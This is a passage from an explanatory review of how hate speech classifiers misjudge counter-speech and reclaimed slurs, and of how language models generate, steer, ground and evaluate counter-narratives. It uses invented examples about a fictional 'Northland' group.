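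Reclaimed slurs cause a similar error. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves with pride or affection, and a classifier that has learned the word as an insult flags it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing a racial, homophobic or misogynistic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

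The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority label, scoring between -0.10 and 0.30 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the racial slur, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a free moderation model, flagged all the reclaimed uses, although its developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations.

These results are less damning than they look, partly because the systems were mostly models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The annotators were also asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot know. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information rather than from misinterpreting the text.

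That may also explain why definitions helped less here than they did with mention. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, GPT-4o improved and Llama 3 got worse. The F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient towards both kinds of use. Whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on who wrote it, which a definition doesn't reveal, while a reply that quotes hate usually shows in its own text that the writer rejects it.

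These errors most affect the people whom hate speech attacks. Rieger and Haim note that targeted groups are often among those most likely to engage in counter-speech or benefit from it. A Black user who answers a racist comment may write in African American English, name Black people, and quote the slur, each of which can raise the reply's hate speech score. An outsider who makes the same point in standard English is less likely to be flagged. A platform that wants to spare targets the work of replying may therefore unintentionally block those who choose to reply. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removals led disabled users to censor themselves or leave.

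### Removing, hiding and downranking

A platform can delete the content its classifier flags or take other measures. Hartmann and colleagues list several, including warning labels, age limits, temporary holds and no longer recommending the content. Removing a reply means no one can see it. Hiding a reply puts it behind a warning or holds it until a moderator has looked at it. Downranking a reply leaves it up but moves it lower in the thread.

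Delaying or downranking a counter-narrative can do nearly as much damage as removing it, because bystanders need to see it together with the comment it answers. If a moderator takes a day to release a reply, many people will have read the comment without it. Downranking can even reverse the intended effect. "People from Northland only move here to live off our taxes" contains no slur and might get a hate speech score of 0.3, while "Calling Northlanders parasites is vile" might get 0.7. A site that downranked comments with higher scores would leave the slander near the top and bury the objection. The person who objected could still see the reply and might never learn that the site had downranked it.

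Human review helps only if the comments that the model misjudges reach a person. Some systems send moderators only the comments that score near the threshold and handle the rest automatically. A counter-narrative that quotes a slur may score so high that it skips review. Jigsaw advised Perspective users against full automation, for the more general reason that models make mistakes.

### Recognising counter-speech in order to protect it

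A platform could instead train a second classifier to recognise counter-speech, then exempt those replies from removal, send them to a moderator, or show them higher in the thread. Developers build such a classifier much as they build a hate speech detector, and many give it the comment being answered as well as the reply. That ought to help, since a reply such as "That's simply not true" is counter-speech only if the comment it answers is hateful.

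*Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content (2025)* lists F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.97 for earlier detectors. The highest score comes from a German study by Garland and colleagues, which used data from a period when users openly identified themselves with either an extreme right-wing group or a counter-speech movement. Telling two organised groups apart is probably much easier than finding counter-speech among everything else people write.

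Results on ordinary conversations are weaker. In *Counter hate speech detection in Youtube conversations*, Fialho, Ribeiro and colleagues tested four transformers on pairs of Portuguese comments, each a reply and an earlier comment. The F1 scores for counter-speech were between 0.33 and 0.42, though the test set held only 28 examples of it. They also rebuilt a 2022 English model with a reported score of 0.44, and got 0.47. Three of the four models wrongly labelled as hate speech a reply that told someone it was sad to talk about sexual orientations as "teams".

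Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, report a much better F1 of 0.79 for constructive speech in English and Danish. They define constructive speech as a prosocial attitude, such as disapproving of hostility or siding with a victim. Giving the models the comment being answered raised the best model's average F1 across all three tasks only from 0.816 to 0.820. On constructive speech alone, it made that model slightly better and another slightly worse.

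The gap between 0.42 and 0.79 may come more from the data than from better models. About 1,440 of the 7,388 examples were constructive. The data included 1,000 replies from Reddit and Gab that earlier researchers had selected as prosocial answers to hate, so these could account for well over half of the constructive examples. According to Möhle and colleagues, that earlier collection got its counter-speech from crowd workers. Replies written for a study may be easier to recognise than ones written in anger, and may need less context. The annotators also often disagreed about constructive speech, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for the English tweets and 0.36 for the larger Danish set.

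Even a mediocre counter-speech detector could be useful if the platform applied it only to comments it had already flagged. If 144 of 1,000 flagged comments were counter-speech, as in the German keyword sample, a detector that recognised 70% of counter-speech and mistook 10% of other comments for it would clear about 101 counter-speech replies and 86 other comments. If the platform used the same detector to choose replies to promote from 1,000 unfiltered comments, of which perhaps 10 were counter-speech, it would find seven of them and select 99 other comments by mistake. Choosing replies to promote is therefore much harder than rechecking flagged ones, and the mistakes are worse because the platform might promote hate.

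Möhle and colleagues had this difficulty when they used a classifier to collect counter-speech. Their samples of 810 tweets contained about 86 examples with the classifier and 60 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The classifier processed each comment in isolation, and they suspect that context would have helped.

An exemption for counter-speech also invites abuse. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could present hateful content as quotation or counter-speech to get it past a more tolerant system. Some comments are both hateful and counter-speech, such as a reply that defends one group by insulting another. Dencker and colleagues let annotators label a comment as both hateful and constructive, but a platform would still have to decide what to do with it.

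### Using detection against critics

Detection can also help people silence their critics on purpose. Obermaier and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use it to watch dissidents, and that attackers could mass-produce hate speech aimed at counter-speakers, which would discourage others from speaking up. They present these as risks to plan for, not as incidents they have investigated.

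Some related harms are better documented. Rieger and Haim cite studies showing that journalists, activists, women and minorities receive a disproportionate share of hate speech and coordinated harassment. They also describe Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and spread disinformation through dozens of websites imitating Western news outlets. Its operators seem to have relied largely on AI, and investigators linked the sites to a Russian company, the Social Design Agency. The campaign shows that political operators use AI on a large scale, but not that they use it to find and attack critics. Harassment doesn't prove automated detection either, because harassers can find many counter-speakers by reading the replies to a popular post.

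The warning is still plausible, because a tool that recognises counter-speech in order to protect it also identifies the people who write it. Dencker and colleagues restrict access to the comments they collected but have published their best models. Publishing the models is useful because it lets researchers study counter-speech and check the models for bias.

Accuracy also matters less to an attacker than to a platform. A platform that acts on a wrong label may delete a lawful reply or leave hate in place. Someone who wants to intimidate critics loses little by also harassing a few people who never criticised anyone. A detector that is too weak to protect counter-speech could therefore be good enough for finding people to attack. A government that prompts a language model to find hate speech could also easily change the prompt to find insults to officials instead.

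Counter-speakers would have trouble withstanding such an attack. Replying to hate is already emotionally and mentally tiring, and Rieger and Haim warn that AI-amplified hate can quickly exceed what individuals can answer.

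## Deciding whether and how to reply

People who answer hate online can't answer all of it, and classifiers flag some comments that aren't hateful. Someone therefore has to choose, or set a rule for choosing, which comments get a reply. A reply might help if the comment is hateful, but it falsely accuses the commenter if the comment is harmless.

### A rule for replying

Let p be the probability that a comment is hateful, b the net benefit of answering it if it is, and c the harm of accusing its author if it isn't. The expected benefit of a reply is pb and the expected harm is (1 − p)c, so a reply is worthwhile only if

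pb > (1 − p)c

Adding pc to both sides gives p(b + c) > c. If b is positive, this means that

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose that answering a hateful comment does one unit of good and a false accusation does four units of harm. Then p has to exceed 4 / (1 + 4), or 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, but c should arguably be larger than b. One reply rarely changes much, whereas an innocent person may resent the accusation for a long time, and classifiers often flag people who were defending the group.

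The rule requires a real probability, not a raw classifier score. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 8,000 hateful comments and 19,800 harmless ones. A bot that answered all of them would do 8,000 units of good and 79,200 units of harm. If a person read the flagged comments first and discarded the harmless ones, most of that harm would disappear. But reading and writing take effort whether or not the comment is hateful. If that effort counts as half a unit of harm per reply, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

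The threshold also depends heavily on b. If c is still 4 and we ignore the effort, a benefit of 4 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and a benefit of 0.25 raises it to 0.94. If b is zero, the expected benefit is zero whatever p is, so no gain in detector accuracy justifies a reply. If b is negative, because replies tend to backfire, a reply does harm even when the comment is certainly hateful, and a better detector would not prevent that harm.

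Whether to reply depends partly on the wording of the reply, because careful wording can reduce c. Under a harmless comment, "Most people who came here from Northland have jobs" would only seem odd, while "Stop spreading hate" would be an accusation. If milder wording cut c from 4 to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

The rule only compares replying with doing nothing. A platform can also delete the comment, which may be better than replying even when replying is better than doing nothing.

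### What changes the benefit

Charities that deal with online abuse look at much more than the text of a comment. For *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five British organisations that work on gender-based violence. The participants wanted to know when the comment was posted, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its author had, whether the author often posted such comments, and how well the author seemed to know the target.

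A comment's reach matters because most of the people a reply might influence are bystanders. In interviews for *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how bystanders reacted to a counter-speech chatbot called Civilbot, participants cautioned against answering every hateful comment. They thought replies were most valuable under highly visible posts, which often set the tone for the discussion. This was their opinion rather than a measured effect, but it makes sense because if a reply helps each reader a little, its total benefit grows with the number of readers.

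The comment's place in the thread also affects how many people will see a reply. A reply near the top may reach most people who open the thread, but almost nobody may see one beneath two hundred other comments. Timing matters too, since a reply can't help readers who have already left.

If several people have already objected, another reply probably adds little and may look like a pile-on. When many people attack one person at once ("dogpiling"), though, Dinkar and colleagues suggest that the number of replies may matter more than their quality.

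The author may not be open to persuasion. Two of the charities pointed out that the same hateful message can come from someone with a huge following or from a young person drifting towards extremism. They favoured sarcasm or shaming for the person with the following and a kinder reply for the young person, such as asking what they would think if the target were their sister. Participants in the Civilbot study doubted that replies alone would change people who post hate repeatedly. b is smaller when the author won't listen, but it can still be positive if bystanders or the target benefit.

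Software often lacks this information. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 computer science papers on counter-speech and found that the existing datasets don't record details such as a comment's reach. About 43% of the papers didn't mention which group the hate speech attacked. A model trained on such data can learn what a reply looks like but not when one is worth sending. Platforms have view counts and posting histories, so they are better placed to make this decision than an outside charity or researcher.

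Another approach is to direct counter-speech at whole debates instead of single comments. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 64,223 German-language comments on X about climate change for qualities such as civility, reasoning and storytelling. They propose using such ratings to choose the debates. The ratings could help identify discussions that are going badly, but they wouldn't show whether a reply would improve them.

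### Reasons to withhold a reply

A reply can draw attention to a comment that hardly anyone would otherwise have seen. If a reply reduces the harm to each reader by a quarter but doubles the number of readers, total harm rises by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). With the same reduction per reader, total harm falls only if the readership grows by less than a third. *Echoes of Norms* warns that replies may also cause recommendation algorithms to spread a post faster. The charities had a similar worry that a new reply could bring old posts back into view.

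Extreme comments such as "Northlanders are vermin" often leave nothing to discuss, and a patient answer may only give the author the attention they wanted. Many participants in the Civilbot study preferred removal or suspension in such cases.

Remarks that people make out of ignorance or as clumsy jokes are at the other end of the scale. One participant imagined writing such a comment without much malice and said they would feel wronged if the bot treated them as ill-intentioned. A harsh reply could then push the commenter towards the view it was meant to challenge. In the rule, b can therefore be negative even when p is 1.

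Safety is another reason. The charities weighed the value of stepping in against the risk to themselves, and some had strict policies against engaging with abusers at all. A bot removes the risk to the person replying, but perhaps not to the target. Two of the charities said that in small communities and ethnic minority groups, abusers often know their targets personally, so an abuser angered by a reply may know whom to retaliate against.

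Some Civilbot participants thought that too much automation could discourage people from replying themselves, which would be a loss if targets value hearing from their fellow citizens.

Baider (2023), in *Accountability Issues, Online Covert Hate Speech, and the Efficacy of Counter-Speech*, observes that ignoring a hateful message can deprive it of fuel but can also imply that such speech is acceptable. Which effect matters more probably depends on the size of the audience. Silence may look like consent under a comment with thirty thousand readers, but hardly anyone will notice it under a comment with three.

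### Strategies for a reply

Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project and her colleagues drew up the best-known list of counter-speech strategies, which has eight entries. The table shows each one applied to the invented comment that people from Northland only come to live off taxes.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Presenting facts | "Most people who came here from Northland have jobs." |
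| Pointing out a contradiction or hypocrisy | "Last week you said they were taking all our jobs. Which is it?" |
| Warning of consequences | "This breaks the site's rules, and you could lose your account." |
| Claiming an affiliation with the author or the target | "I've lived here all my life too, and I'm glad they came." |
| Denouncing the comment | "That's a prejudiced thing to say about a whole group of people." |
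| Using humour | "My Northlander neighbour leaves for work at five. Strange way to avoid a job." |
| Using images | A chart of the council's employment figures |
| Choosing a particular tone | "It sounds as though money is tight. It is for us too, but they aren't the cause." |

The entries on the list differ in kind. Facts and contradictions concern a reply's content, images are a medium, and any of these can take different tones. Baider's version leaves out images and splits tone into positive and hostile. Not every entry makes a counter-narrative. A warning can easily become a threat, and a denunciation offers no facts or reasons unless the writer adds some.

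Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, expanded the list to 25 strategies after interviewing practitioners and reviewing earlier research. They sorted these into five groups: defusing or distracting, engaging with the author's perspective, appealing to shared values, standing up for victims, and giving information. They treat images as a way of delivering a reply, not as a strategy. Their additions include paraphrasing the author's grievance, as in "So you're worried about where your taxes go?", and saying that a stereotyped trait isn't unique to the group, as in "Every town has people on benefits, wherever they were born."

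The longer list also helps to separate strategies that share a name. Schirch and colleagues point out that some studies of "empathy" don't make clear whether the empathy is for the victim or the attacker. "I'm sorry you had to read that" expresses empathy for the victim, while "I can see you're angry" expresses it for the attacker and may make a victim who reads it feel worse.

A single reply can combine strategies for different readers. One charity in the study by Dinkar and colleagues suggested using the same message to shut down the person who posted the hate speech, support the target and inform bystanders. That may be hard to fit into a short comment, and each part can undercut the others. For example, the person who posted the hate speech is unlikely to consider the facts in a reply that also humiliates them.

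*Echoes of Norms* proposes choosing a reply strategy according to the commenter's motive: reasoning for ignorance, an emotional appeal for anger that comes from personal experience, and condemnation for attention-seeking. This is sensible if the motive is known, but it is rarely clear from one short comment, and a system that guesses wrong may reply with statistics to someone who is distressed.

### Forecasting what happens after a reply

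Some researchers have tried to predict how a conversation will go after a reply, mostly with data from Reddit, a site divided into thousands of forums. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, collected 1.38 million comments from 39 forums and used a classifier to find the hateful ones. They then scored the incivility of the conversations that followed 34,115 replies to them:

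S = αU − (1 − α)C

U is the sum of the square roots of the number of uncivil comments each person posted, and C is the same sum for civil comments. With α set at 0.8, one uncivil comment cancels out four civil ones from four different people. The square root gives less weight to one person's repeated comments, so five uncivil comments score 4.0 if they come from five people but about 1.8 if they come from one. On 194 pairs of conversations where two annotators agreed which was more uncivil, the formula matched their judgment 94.3% of the time.

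Next, they trained a transformer to read the hateful comment and the reply and predict whether the incivility that followed would be high (the top quarter of scores), medium (the middle half) or low (the bottom quarter). The best versions had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.32 for always answering "medium". When a model only had to separate the 5% of replies with the worst aftermath from the 5% with the best, its F1 was 0.75. The two best versions found only 23% and 27% of the replies followed by low incivility, which are the ones that anyone choosing a reply would want.

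A follow-up, *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (Yu, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), also took account of friendly behaviour such as empathy and politeness, but did no better. The best model had an F1 of 0.51 on 38,041 replies, and GPT-4o had 0.42. In the medium category, 92% of the replies got no response, which could mean that the reply ended the quarrel or that nobody read it.

Song, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Discord*, tried to predict only what the hateful commenter would do. They studied 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counter-speech from Reddit. The commenter returned with another hateful comment in 20% of cases, returned without one in 47%, and didn't return in 33%. They left out counter-speech that nobody answered, so the true share of commenters who don't return must be higher.

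Authors were more likely to return after replies with more negative words and more uses of "you". Their comments were more often hateful after aggressive replies than after respectful ones. A heated argument tends to produce both aggressive replies and hateful answers to them, so these findings don't show that the wording caused the reaction.

Song and colleagues' best model, based on BERT, had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.46 for a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. The comparison is probably unfair, because BERT's averages are consistent with a test set with equal numbers of the three outcomes, while Llama's are consistent with the natural mix. The researchers also chained two BERT models, one predicting whether the author would return and the other whether they would be hateful if they did. The models had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82 separately but only 0.53 together, so 0.77 may be well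 above what the method would achieve in use. Newer language models might forecast better than GPT-4o or Llama 3, but much of what matters, such as the author's mood and who else is reading, isn't in the text.

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, used forecasts to choose replies and to train a model to write them. They built a classifier to predict incivility and tested several methods with Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. In one, they prompted the model for a reply that would lead to a civil conversation. In another, they generated up to ten replies and kept the one with the best forecast. They also fine-tuned the model on existing replies, including real ones that had led to civil conversations.

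The last method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. A reply's reward was 2 points if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model's output. Two graduate assistants then judged 50 replies from each of three methods.

| Source of the replies | Predicted to lead to low incivility | Judged effective by people |
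|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 23% | not judged |
| Prompt asking for a civil outcome | 54% | not judged |
| Best of ten replies to that prompt | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with civil outcomes | 18% | not judged |
| Crowd workers | 27% | not judged |

The 86% is much less impressive than it looks, because the same classifier chose the replies and graded them. On real conversations, its predictions of low incivility were right only 32% of the time. Human judges ranked the three methods in the opposite order from the classifier and found half of the best-of-ten replies unsuitable. Many prompted replies read like essays or letters, and one began with a title and an introduction. Hong and colleagues didn't post any of the replies, which they thought would be difficult and arguably unethical, so nobody knows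 what conversations would have followed.

They defend the classifier as a way to compare replies, citing F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 from *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*. But those scores come from separating replies with very good outcomes from replies with very bad ones, usually under different comments. Choosing between ten replies to one comment is harder, because the classifier can't use differences between comments. In that earlier work, a basic model given only the hateful comment had an F1 of 0.42, and adding the reply raised it only to 0.46.

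Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't give us b, the benefit of a reply. That benefit is the difference between what happens with the reply and what would have happened without it, and all these models learned from comments that someone had answered. A thread may stay civil after a reply because it was going to stay civil anyway. To measure the difference, researchers have to leave some comparable comments unanswered, preferably at random.

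## How counter-narratives are generated and checked

Software that writes counter-narratives mostly learns from collections of hateful comments paired with replies. Real threads are a poor source because many people who answer hate online are hostile themselves, so researchers have usually had people write the replies for them.

### Collections of replies

The hateful comments in CONAN were written for the dataset, as were the replies. Chung and colleagues had two trainers per language, at NGOs in Britain, France and Italy, write about 50 short Islamophobic texts that covered the usual arguments against Islam. Other staff then wrote up to five replies to each text, and could also invent a hateful comment and answer it. The dataset avoids real posts because shared collections of tweets shrink as users delete them, and because publishing real replies could have exposed the staff to attack.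 A reply took about eight minutes on average, and the sessions produced 4,078 pairs: 1,288 in English, 1,719 in French and 1,071 in Italian.

CONAN's often-cited total of 15,024 pairs includes paraphrases and translations, most of which contain no new argument. Hired annotators paraphrased each hateful comment twice, attached the same replies to the paraphrases, and translated the French and Italian pairs into English. The whole collection contains replies to 248 hateful comments, all about Muslims, so a model trained on it learns from many replies to very few comments.

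Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, collected real conversations by searching ten Reddit forums and a month of posts on the social network Gab for hateful keywords. They paid crowd workers to mark the hateful posts in each conversation and write a reply of up to 140 characters. The dataset has 5,020 conversations from Reddit, 11,825 from Gab and about 41,700 replies, all in English. Nobody posted the replies, so the dataset can't show how people would have reacted to them.

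The crowd workers often named the offending word and asked the author to stop using it. *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020) compared 100 comment-reply pairs from each of these collections with 100 pairs that other researchers had gathered from Twitter. Half of the Twitter replies were hostile. None of the crowd workers' replies were hostile, but 76 of them only denounced the comment, compared with 10 of those by NGO staff.

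To produce more good replies, Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on CONAN's English pairs and used it to generate both the comment and the reply for 2,700 new pairs. Three non-experts scored the replies from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good), with two of them scoring each pair. Only 10% of the pairs got at least a 2 from both scorers, and 62% got a zero from at least one. NGO staff then reviewed a sample of the drafts and accepted, edited or rejected each one.

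The strictest filter let through a disproportionate number of generic replies, such as "This is not true", because scorers agree most easily on replies that fit almost any comment. Tekiroğlu and colleagues also trained a classifier to do the filtering, and the versions with very high precision tended to select replies like "Evidence please?"

Newer collections cover more groups and add evidence. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* describes ML-MTCONAN-KN, which attaches background knowledge to each pair. In *Counter with Evidence!*, Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) built FactualCS to train and test replies that use sources. Six annotators sorted the FactualCS comments by type and, for comments with checkable claims, recorded a search query and the evidence it returned.

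| Collection | Size | Languages | Groups attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 4,078 original pairs | English, French, Italian | Muslims |
| Reddit and Gab | 16,845 conversations, about 41,700 replies | English | Various |
| ML-MTCONAN-KN | 2,384 pairs with background knowledge | Basque, English, Italian, Spanish | Women, people of colour, migrants, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people |
| FactualCS | 4,784 pairs | English | 14 categories, from immigrants to occupations |

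Just over half of the comments in FactualCS either dehumanise a group (1,124) or express disgust or opinion without a factual claim (1,297). If that share is roughly typical, a fact-based reply has nothing to correct in about half of hateful comments, although it can still offer reasons.

### Fine-tuned models

The simplest system looks up an existing reply instead of writing a new one. Chung and colleagues tested this on 100 real hateful tweets. For each tweet, they used weighted word counts to find the closest match in CONAN's English pairs and returned the expert-written reply attached to it. Annotators agreed that the reply was very relevant for 18% of the tweets, or 27% once the paraphrased comments were added to the database.

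A fine-tuned language model writes a new reply instead. For a comment c and a reply r made up of the words r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the model assigns the probability

p(r | c) = p(r₁ | c) × p(r₂ | c, r₁) × p(r₃ | c, r₁, r₂) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights to maximise the sum of log p(r | c) over all the pairs in the collection, so the model learns to assign high probability to the collected replies. This objective does not reward a reply for being true or for changing anyone's behaviour. The model's replies can therefore be only as well informed as the people it imitates, and it can learn to write replies that sound factual without learning the facts.

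The program writes a reply by drawing one word at a time from the model's probabilities. Tekiroğlu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely next words until their probabilities add up to 90% and picks at random among them. This varies the replies but excludes the very unlikely words that turn a sentence into nonsense.

GPT-2 was trained on eight million web pages before its fine-tuning, which greatly helped it produce new replies. It scored 0.70 on a measure of how far its replies differed from the training replies, while a model trained on CONAN alone scored 0.10 and mostly copied them. GPT-2 repeated itself much more after training on the crowd workers' replies than after training on CONAN.

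### Steering the tone

Fine-tuning gives little control over any single reply. *CounterGeDi* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding a classifier that intervenes at every word. Let s be the hateful comment plus the reply so far, x a possible next word, and a an attribute such as politeness. The program then chooses the next word from

p(x | s, a) ∝ p_LM(x | s) × p(a | s, x)^ω

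The first factor is the language model's ordinary probability for the word. The second is the classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be polite if that word comes next, and the exponent ω sets how much this estimate counts. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reply so far is "Anyone who believes that is", and the language model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.30 and "mistaken" 0.10. The classifier puts the probability of politeness at 0.1 after "stupid" and 0.8 after "mistaken". With ω = 1, the products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "mistaken" becomes the likelier word. With ω = 2, they are 0.003 and 0.064, so "stupid" becomes very unlikely. With ω = 0, the classifier has no influence. To control several attributes, the formula includes one classifier factor for each attribute.

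The classifier is a small language model trained on both polite and impolite text. It compares how likely a reply's words are in each kind. This can steer replies away from aggression because polite and impolite writing use different words. It would work badly for steering them toward the truth, since "most of them have jobs" and "few of them have jobs" look equally natural.

### Prompted models and invented facts

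A large language model can write a counter-narrative without special training. A user can give it the hateful comment and instructions (a zero-shot prompt), or also include a few sample replies (a few-shot prompt). The results are fluent, but they may lack substance or be false.

Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025), in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on 152 posts from X that promoted conspiracy theories, such as claims about a "deep state" or engineered weather. Their prompt described four strategies: cite fact-checks, explain what really happened, tell a story, or encourage critical thinking. They read all 456 replies and rated them against 12 criteria.

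Many replies were superficial and used the same stock phrases, and the models mostly avoided telling stories. About 10% contained invented material, including sources and figures, that was often hard to spot. Llama 3 and Mistral also frequently added hashtags such as "#QAnon", which would have helped promote the theory.

Only 17 of the posts contained hate speech, so the 10% figure applies to conspiracy theories. The models often ignored the hate in those 17 posts or answered it too warmly. The tests date from late 2024 and two of the three models were small, so the rate for a current model is probably lower. But the prompt asked for fact-checks from models that couldn't look anything up, which would make a newer model prone to the same error.

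Safety guardrails may be one cause of bland replies. Developers add them to language models, through training or instructions, to prevent harmful text, and hateful comments can trigger them. *Is Safer Better?* (2024), by Helena Bonaldi and colleagues, compared a model's replies with and without guardrails. The replies written without guardrails were significantly more cogent, or better argued (p = 0.017). They were also more direct but rarely toxic, and raters found the two sets about equally suitable.

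That result comes from a single comparison, but it suggests that some dull replies come from excessive caution rather than a lack of ability. A developer could partly fix this by telling the model plainly that its task is to argue against the comment. The result doesn't justify switching a platform's guardrails off, because a bot that answers thousands of strangers will meet inputs that no test covered, and a rare toxic reply could do more harm than many bland ones.

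### Retrieval-augmented generation

One reason to work on the facts is that they seem to account for most of the persuasive effect, at least against conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes conversations with an AI reduce belief in such theories. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its answers, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The single message most resembles a counter-narrative, but the people in these experiments were discussing a theory they believed, which is quite different from being corrected in public for insulting a minority.

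In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks for documents first and then writes from them. It usually takes four steps:

1. Turn the comment and every document in the collection into embeddings (lists of numbers).
2. Compare the comment's embedding with each document's, and rank the documents by similarity.
3. Put the best few documents, or a summary of them, into the prompt together with the comment.
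4. Have the language model write a reply based on that material.

The comparison can be as simple as multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a comment at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a document at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0), so the system would use the first document. For the comment about people from Northland living off taxes, the top results might include the council's employment figures and a report on benefit claims. They might also include a newspaper column making the same accusation, because the score measures how similar the texts' subjects are, not whether their claims are true. Someone therefore has to decide which documents go into the collection.

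Damo, Petiot and colleagues (2026), in *PEACE 2.0*, built their collection from 32,792 documents published by the United Nations and the European Union, split into about 3.2 million paragraphs. The system finds the three paragraphs most similar to a comment. A language model summarises them, then uses the summary and the comment to write the reply. The system also shows users the paragraphs so they can check them.

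Three trained annotators rated 100 replies, half of them written with retrieval, on a scale from 1 to 5. For openly hateful comments, the average informativeness rating rose from 2.52 without retrieval to 4.66 with it, and persuasiveness rose from 2.64 to 4.68. For implicit hate, informativeness rose from 2.86 to 4.80 and persuasiveness from 3.22 to 4.94.

It is less clear whether the replies stuck to their sources. Damo and colleagues ran a model that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Contradiction was rare (0.05 or less), but the score for evidence implying the reply was also low, at 0.18 for explicit hate and 0.15 for implicit hate. A low score for a whole reply doesn't prove that its facts are wrong, because the reply may include an appeal to decency, which no document implies. A better check would split the reply into separate claims and look for support for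 each one. The choice of documents is also a limit, since UN and EU texts are useful for explaining that migrants have rights but much less so for showing how many people from Northland have jobs in a particular town.

### Choosing the evidence to fit the comment

Nath and colleagues' system, FIRE, classifies the comment before it searches. It uses two copies of a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, one to analyse the comment and the other to write the reply. Neither copy is fine-tuned.

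FIRE first finds similar comments in the training part of FactualCS. It takes the most similar examples of each of the five types (misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanising and non-factual) and picks the type with the highest average similarity. It then calculates what share of the nearest examples overall belong to that type. If four of the five nearest are stereotypes, the share is 0.8. When the share is high, FIRE gives the analysing model examples of that type only. Otherwise, it gives the model examples of the two most likely types, and the model must choose one and justify the choice.

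The analysing model then identifies the group under attack and writes a search query. FIRE runs a web search for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, but not for the other two types. The writing model receives the analysis, the examples and any evidence from the search. In a check of 100 search results, 92% of the evidence came from institutions or mainstream sources.

| System | Right type and matching reply | Factuality score |
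|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 0.702 | 0.969 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.664 | 0.832 |
| FIRE without stored examples | 0.599 | 0.795 |
| FIRE without the analysing model | 0.507 | 0.620 |
| Best fine-tuned rival (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) | 0.632 | 0.810 |
| The same rival, not fine-tuned but given one stored example | 0.379 | 0.715 |

The factuality score measures whether the evidence recorded in FactualCS supports a reply. Most of the rival systems never saw any evidence, so a rival that cited a true fact from another source could score badly. Nath and colleagues put FIRE's advantage at about 12%, but the scores in their table imply nearly 20%. For four of the six fine-tuned rivals, the table also gives identical scores, to three decimal places, for factuality and for matching the type. This looks like a copying error, though the best rival isn't one of the four.

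Comparing FIRE with reduced versions of itself is more informative because the models stay the same. Removing the web search lowered the score by 0.137, and removing the analysing model lowered it by 0.349, so working out what a comment claims apparently mattered more than searching the web. Thirty annotators also preferred FIRE's replies to those of a fine-tuned Llama model in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

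One of FIRE's sample replies cites Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, to rebut a comment claiming that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. One counterexample logically refutes a claim about everyone, but a prejudiced reader can easily call Khan an exception. A statistic about ordinary Muslims might be harder to dismiss.

### Replies aimed at the stereotype

Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, tested whether a model writes better replies when it gets a description of the stereotype behind a comment. They used 496 comments from ML-MTCONAN-KN in English, Spanish and Italian, and three native speakers per language labelled each one. One label recorded whether the comment generalised about everyone in the group, most of them, or something fixed in their nature. Another recorded the kind of trait it attributed to them, such as being a moral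 or criminal threat, being a drain on the economy, or having low intelligence. The comment about Northland would probably be labelled as describing most of the group as an economic drain.

The researchers gave several language models with seven to nine billion parameters the comment alone, the comment with a sentence stating the implied stereotype, the comment with the labels, or the comment with both. Three people per language then rated the replies to 25 comments from the best model, Ministral, and chose their favourite reply for each comment.

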